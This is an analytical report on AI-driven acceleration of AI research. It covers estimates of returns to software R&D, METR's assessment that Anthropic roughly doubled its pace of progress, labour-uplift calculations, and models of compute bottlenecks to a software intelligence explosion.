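| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 |

Some of these inputs rest on very little evidence. For instance, the two-year doubling time for logic solvers was inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore gives chess the most weight. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it resembles modern AI research more closely. Both choices are reasonable, but the chess estimate is below the threshold and the vision estimate is above it.

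Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They argue that the vision figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that efficiency does not capture, and that including each could as much as double the figure. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of hardware, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. They conclude that acceleration is at least fairly likely, but that nobody can be confident either way.

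Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers, and covered language models as well as computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, so acceleration in that field looks likely if the method is right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

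They also tried a measure closer to what an AI company actually does. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. Based on OpenAI's research budget, they give compute a weight of two-thirds. In their formula, r is the growth of efficiency divided by the weighted growth of the inputs, all in natural logarithms:

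r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value is almost exactly at the threshold. It also rests on growth rates alone, the method that went wrong for chess.

But all these figures describe what happens when the whole research effort grows. In a software intelligence explosion, labour would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, only the share 1 − ε of the effort then benefits from more efficient software, so the condition for acceleration becomes

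(1 − ε) × r > 1

With a compute weight of two-thirds, r has to be above 3 for research to speed up. This is equivalent to dividing all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and the OpenAI figure becomes 0.32. Eth and Davidson only halve their range for the same problem, because they expect automated researchers to find ways around it, such as running smaller experiments. This adjustment can change whether the formula predicts acceleration or a slowdown.

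### Why the true value could be higher or lower

Estimates of past software progress differ widely. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Replacing the threefold figure in the OpenAI calculation with tenfold would raise r from 0.96 to about 2.0, but the reduction for fixed compute would then bring it down to only 0.67.

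The same essay gives a strong reason to think that the estimate of r is too high. Some methods save more computing power the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Measured efficiency can therefore rise because companies train larger models with a method they already have. An estimate that credits all of that rise to researchers overstates what more researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. This applies less to progress from better data, which may account for most of the gains, according to the essay. The essay concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year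 at around 15%.

Whose effort to count is also unclear. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique for training very deep networks that came largely from computer vision. Figures for a single company leave out the academic research it builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than those at companies. If so, including them would raise r, because the same progress would have come from slower growth in effort.

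The derivation holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a model runs, since that determines how many copies fit on the chips. But most data on AI measure how much compute developers need to train a model of a given ability. Better training can produce a more capable researcher, but it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. If ability matters much more than the number of researchers, existing estimates of r may be too low. Ho and Whitfill note that the estimates could also be too high, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

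### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about acceleration. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

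Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists. The model splits the feedback into separate effects and combines them into an overall strength. If the effects multiply, their errors do too, so three effects that were each too low by a factor of two would make the loop look eight times too weak.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, are cautious about such numbers. In a note for METR (2026), they call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain relationship is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

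Naam's loop strength and r are different quantities, but each has a threshold that separates self-sustaining progress from progress that dies out, so they can be roughly compared. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 is above the threshold. With compute held fixed, the range falls to 0.4 to 0.63, and returns would have to be 1.6 to 2.5 times higher to reach 1. The OpenAI figure would have to be about three times higher. The treatment of compute can therefore explain a factor of about three in the disagreement. Naam's factor of five to ten requires further pessimistic assumptions, most plausibly about how much improved models would help find better algorithms.

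The other major difference is how much of the research AI does. The condition r > 1 assumes full automation, so every gain in efficiency enlarges the whole research workforce. People still make many of the important decisions, and a more efficient model does little to speed up that work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from its efficiency at those tasks. In that model, long-run acceleration depends on whichever of the two has the lower returns, so efficiency gains would not be enough if AI were slow to take over the remaining tasks.

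Naam relies on current data from companies, including OpenAI, where automation is incomplete. He means his conclusion to apply to fully autonomous research too, which assumes that today's loop is a good guide to a fully automated one. It may not be, because removing the last human steps could strengthen the loop considerably. However, Eth and Davidson's higher range depends on adjustments that nobody has measured. Naam's figure is good evidence that today's loop is not self-sustaining, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a human-level model.

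His estimate also came before the METR report of 5 November, which Salvaggio cites, on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. The doubling is evidence against Naam's premise that there are no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. A company can double its pace once by handing much of its work to AI, even if each later improvement takes longer than the one before.

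## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. METR made this estimate after unusually close access to the company's data. But Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published report, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

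The estimate is for the pace of progress, meaning how fast the models improve. People often confuse this with labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Labour uplift has to be larger than the gain in pace, because better models also require computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. A laboratory could have a labour uplift of ten and still only double its pace of progress.

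### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

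Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

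The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how difficulty varies among a benchmark's tasks. A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark could be a small or large improvement, depending on how much harder the last tasks are. Under other assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

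The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case its later acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort a trend that mixes their scores with Anthropic's. The public numbers alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

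METR settled on a figure of about two partly because of evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Even the people who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

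Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's, so the doubling is hard to dismiss as promotion by the company.

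The doubling also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

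### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

The team is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Other causes are harder to separate. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first became steeper, and that AI became the main cause later. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's reasons for its 80% figure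 are redacted, so outsiders can check this part of the assessment least.

For now, most of the speedup comes from AI helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

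Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI supplied little extra labour, the acceleration must have come from the same research effort producing more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up many easy improvements. Either explanation, AI labour or more productive research, implies a stronger feedback loop than Davidson had expected, though he does not find the evidence for a lasting acceleration overwhelming. He also thinks that the doubling rules out the strictest views of how much scarce computing power limits research, but that such limits could still appear later.

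### Other explanations for the steeper trend

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic built one unusually large model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored almost six points above the company's earlier AECI trend. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only about one point above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that the Mythos result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or that it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the earlier model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company cannot afford to make such a jump every few months.

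Later data make a single jump a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. But the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If that is right, part of the past year's progress will not recur, but Anthropic is still improving its models considerably faster than before.

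A different explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had already helped OpenAI. The public ECI accelerated in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

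This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when the data include all developers. It also weakens the argument that AI is the cause because the acceleration has lasted. OpenAI's faster rate lasted as well, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress for a long time. The main evidence against this explanation is METR's judgement that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but the basis for that judgement is redacted.

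Benchmarks might also overstate the improvement. If Anthropic had begun to train its models more closely on the kinds of task in its index, scores would have risen faster than ability. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than other developers do, which would make this less likely, but that is one of two possible readings. The newest models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks that can distinguish them. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

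Even if the benchmark gains are real, they may not extend to the rest of research. In an internal test reported by Winsome Marketing, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a research optimisation task, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person given four to eight hours. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, even though it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. An index of gradable tasks mostly measures how well a model carries out specified work, so it could keep rising at twice its earlier rate while the ability to choose a research direction improved no faster than before.

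The jump, the late arrival of reinforcement learning and the bias towards gradable tasks could each be part of the explanation. Together they make a figure between 1.3 and 2 more plausible to an outsider than one between 2 and 3. They don't make it likely that AI has had no effect, since METR saw much more evidence than the index and still concluded that AI was the main cause.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

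Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to the labour uplift it would take. Cotra had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument starts by separating better methods from larger training runs. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and of the methods' efficiency. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from methods, and methods now improve m times as fast, then

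pace of progress = (1 − s) + s × m

For overall progress to be twice as fast as before, progress from methods must be 3 times as fast (m = 3) if methods used to supply half of the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step goes from methods to labour. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula. Research effort is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making methods improve m times as fast takes m² times the labour:

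labour uplift = m² = 4 to 9

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

An uplift of 10 means that researchers get as much done as if they did everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, so replacing each researcher with a team of ten would usually produce a smaller uplift. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

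The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table below repeats the first two steps for different values of the pace. It counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI and assumes that methods previously supplied half of all progress. The last column gives compute a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, so the uplift is m³.

| Measured pace | Pace from AI alone | Speed-up of methods (m) | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, compute weighted two-thirds |
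|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 (METR's judgement) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 | 74 |

Squaring or cubing an estimate magnifies its error, so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes an uplift of 2 to 74. An uplift of 10 is a reasonable middle value, but it is not independent evidence that AI has made researchers ten times as fast.

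Informed people also disagree about how much computing power matters. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, so doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of only about 3.5. In April, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, the company estimated that doubling its overall pace through extra labour would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. If that estimate was right, AI could hardly account for most of a doubled pace by October, because not even Anthropic's staff report an uplift of 40. But extra labour has achieved more than Anthropic expected if METR is right about the cause.

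Cotra may allow too little for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose better methods used to triple efficiency every year, they have now improved 2.6 times as fast for six months, and r is 1.4. Software is then about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and maintaining the pace takes about 1.9 times as much research effort. With equal weights, that means about 3.5 times as much labour, so an uplift of 7 would have to grow to about 24. Staff at Anthropic report half that, which suggests that ideas have not become harder to find so quickly, or that AI has been the main cause of the faster progress for less than six months.

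The calculation also assumes that AECI points measure effective compute. If some of the rise came from tuning models to benchmarks, the required uplift would be smaller.

### How much faster do researchers think they are?

Anthropic's staff give a figure close to Cotra's. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence.

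Earlier polls gave lower numbers. *wunan's shortform* quotes a discussion of an Anthropic document in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. By April 2026, the average for Mythos Preview was about 4x. A rise from 4x to 12x in six months would be remarkable, but the polls may have differed in their questions or respondents. The April poll was also informal, and its 130 respondents chose to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

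METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it provided little information about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Self-reported speedups also call for caution because skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This was partly because they had little experience with AI tools, which is hardly true of Anthropic's staff today. The models are also far better now, so the slowdown itself is out of date. But nobody has shown that programmers have become better at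 judging whether AI helps them.

In August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools and more programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused probably included many of those AI helped most, so the experiment was likely to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It is also hard to measure the time spent on each task when a programmer runs several agents at once. The refusals are some evidence that AI had become useful, although programmers might also prefer to work with AI because it takes less effort.

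When METR (2026) asked about both speed and value in May 2026, respondents reported a median speed increase of 3 times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Speed and value differ because people use AI for many things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might use AI to make an elaborate chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but the chart may have been worth only ten minutes of work.

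The same distinction could mean that the polls and Cotra's calculation agree much less than they seem to. Cotra's 10 is an uplift in useful research, whereas the staff's 12 is probably closer to a speed-up on the tasks they now choose to do. If speed exceeds value at Anthropic by as much as in METR's survey, the staff's 12 would correspond to an uplift in value of roughly 6 to 8.

### What the amount of code implies

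Code is easier to count than research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

We can infer little about speed from the share alone. A company could report 80% with no change in total output, if Claude had taken over work that people used to do, or with five times as much code, if people wrote as much as before and Claude added the rest. The total amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors each merged about 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and about 8 times as much in the second.

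Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used the eightfold increase to estimate the labour uplift, though some colleagues dispute the assumptions. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula. The uplift is then the square root of the increase in code:

labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated speedup barely depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, because changing it has two effects that almost cancel. If the elasticity is low, researchers need both coding and other work, so when AI speeds up coding, they move time to the other work. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If the elasticity is high, they spend more of their time coding, so a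 smaller gain per hour is enough.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift estimate depends more on the quality of the code than on the formula. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as much code for the same job and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6. Some of the code also goes into products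 and doesn't help research.

Kwa thinks these problems are plausible but probably too small to bring the uplift below 2, and estimates it at about 2.5. Much of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code, so a change from concise human code to wordy AI code can't explain all of it. The estimate also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which lowers it.

With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, which is not enough to double Anthropic's pace. If better methods account for between half and two-thirds of progress, the models would improve about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This is close to METR's figure for all developers and within the range METR would not find surprising.

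Kwa's estimate is for the spring, before Anthropic had the models its staff were using in October, so the uplift may have grown since. But faster coding alone is unlikely to account for an uplift of 10, because by the same formula Anthropic's contributors would have to produce a hundred times as much code as they did before 2025. To reach 10, AI would also have to make researchers much faster at the reading, planning and analysis that used to take up the other half of their time.

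## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the acceleration?

Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace even though its training compute grew no faster than before. If a company added labour but no chips, how much more it could speed up would depend on how well that labour could replace experiments.

Sceptics argue that the acceleration couldn't last long without more chips. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will help, so they use chips to train one model with it and one without, then compare the two. A larger and cleverer staff would waste fewer experiments, but once the experiments were chosen as well as possible, the number the chips could run would limit the pace. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would therefore slow however many researchers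 the company had.

AI companies act as if experiments are valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

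### How a ceiling on research speed arises

The Cobb–Douglas formula can't express this objection, because in that formula enough labour makes up for any shortage of chips. Economists use a more general one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = [ε × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−ε) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and ε is the weight of compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute more easily than in Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below 1, both inputs are necessary, and a shortage of either holds research back.

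To find the ceiling, measure both inputs relative to today, so that K and L start at 1. Then keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and only the compute term is left:

maximum research speed = (1/ε)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, ε is one half, so the ceiling is 2 times today's speed if σ is 0.5, and 2^4 = 16 times if σ is 0.8. The table shows how quickly research would approach the ceiling.

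| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 10/11 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

A small change in σ moves the ceiling enormously but barely affects the gain from the first tenfold increase in labour, so present experience is a poor guide to where the ceiling lies. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, the ceiling for a σ of 0.8 is only about 5.

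If research effort has any ceiling, acceleration can't last. Once extra labour stops adding to research effort, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find, even if r is well above 1. The only exception would be if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed human staff could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which is hard to believe.

But the transition could be fast even with a ceiling. Suppose that getting from a human-level model to AGI would take the improvement in methods that researchers would make in five years without AI. At twice that speed, it would take two and a half years. At five times the speed it would take a year, and at sixteen times, less than four months. The real times would be longer, because ideas get harder to find and research would not reach its top speed at once. Still, it would be reasonable to expect AGI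 within a year if you expect a ceiling of 16, but not if you expect a ceiling of 2.

Sceptics have usually taken σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that at this value a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range of economic estimates from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling anywhere between 2 and 100. Even if economists agreed on a value for manufacturing, there would be little reason to expect the same value in AI research.

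### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because the companies were founded at different times, they had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

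The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. σ is large if the company can easily replace people with chips, and zero if it needs them in fixed proportions. The estimate of σ is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute.

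The first version of the calculation measures compute in the usual way, as a number of calculations, and gives a σ of 2.58. Chips had become far cheaper relative to people, and the companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on chips. If they had needed the two together, cheaper chips would have left a larger share for people. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes and there is no ceiling.

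The second version assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the company's largest training runs. It therefore measures compute by how many such experiments it can run. The price of each experiment rose because training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

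So the same 27 observations imply that compute is either no obstacle or an absolute one, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that the first version uses better data. But accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Neither number is very reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This seems inconsistent with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although the two figures are probably based on different definitions of training. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the slope would be unaffected. If the actual ratio changed over the decade, both results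 could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such a change, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant.

The first result also depends heavily on the data and method used. With data only from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Another way of calculating the price of compute gives 0.89. But with equal weights, even 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 300, which is far too high to matter for the step to AGI.

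Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They want AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. Replacing some of the people with AI agents could make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also regard experiments as the best way to improve the evidence, but no company has published such a trial.

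### Could researchers get by with smaller experiments?

Davidson doubts that evidence from factories is a good guide to AI research. Most economic estimates come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise labour many thousandfold. The estimates also tend to cover only a year or so. Over longer periods σ is closer to 1, perhaps because businesses reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. That takes years in a factory, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

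Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median guess was six times faster. That exceeds the ceiling of 5 for a σ of 0.7, even though the company would have no more chips or employees. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the researchers may overrate how much talent matters in their own field.

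A more fundamental argument is that software progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and acceleration depends only on whether r is above 1.

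Better algorithms can ease a shortage of computing power for experiments only if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. If experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the experiments and the final model equally. If each test needs 1% of the computing power used for the largest run, a company can run a hundred tests with that much computing power, however much its software improves.

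Davidson gives two reasons why a shortage of computing power for experiments might not stop the acceleration. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

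Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab disputes the second reply in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which argues that leading laboratories' "small" experiments have become large. A test on hundreds of H100 chips is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more computing power than almost anyone had a few years earlier. On this view, progress continued because experiments kept growing in absolute terms. This would be less of an obstacle than a need for frontier-sized tests, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could still run experiments as large as today's. But the fixed stock would become an obstacle if each new generation of ideas needed larger tests than the last.

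History is also evidence against a low σ if compute is measured in raw calculations. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by very roughly a factor of 100 million, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input, researchers, should by now be a severe bottleneck. If σ is 0.7 and the two inputs matter equally today, chips in 2012 must have been so scarce relative to researchers that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. If the two mattered equally in 2012 instead, additional chips should add almost nothing to progress now, yet companies spend billions on them. The argument is much weaker if compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, because that number has changed much less.

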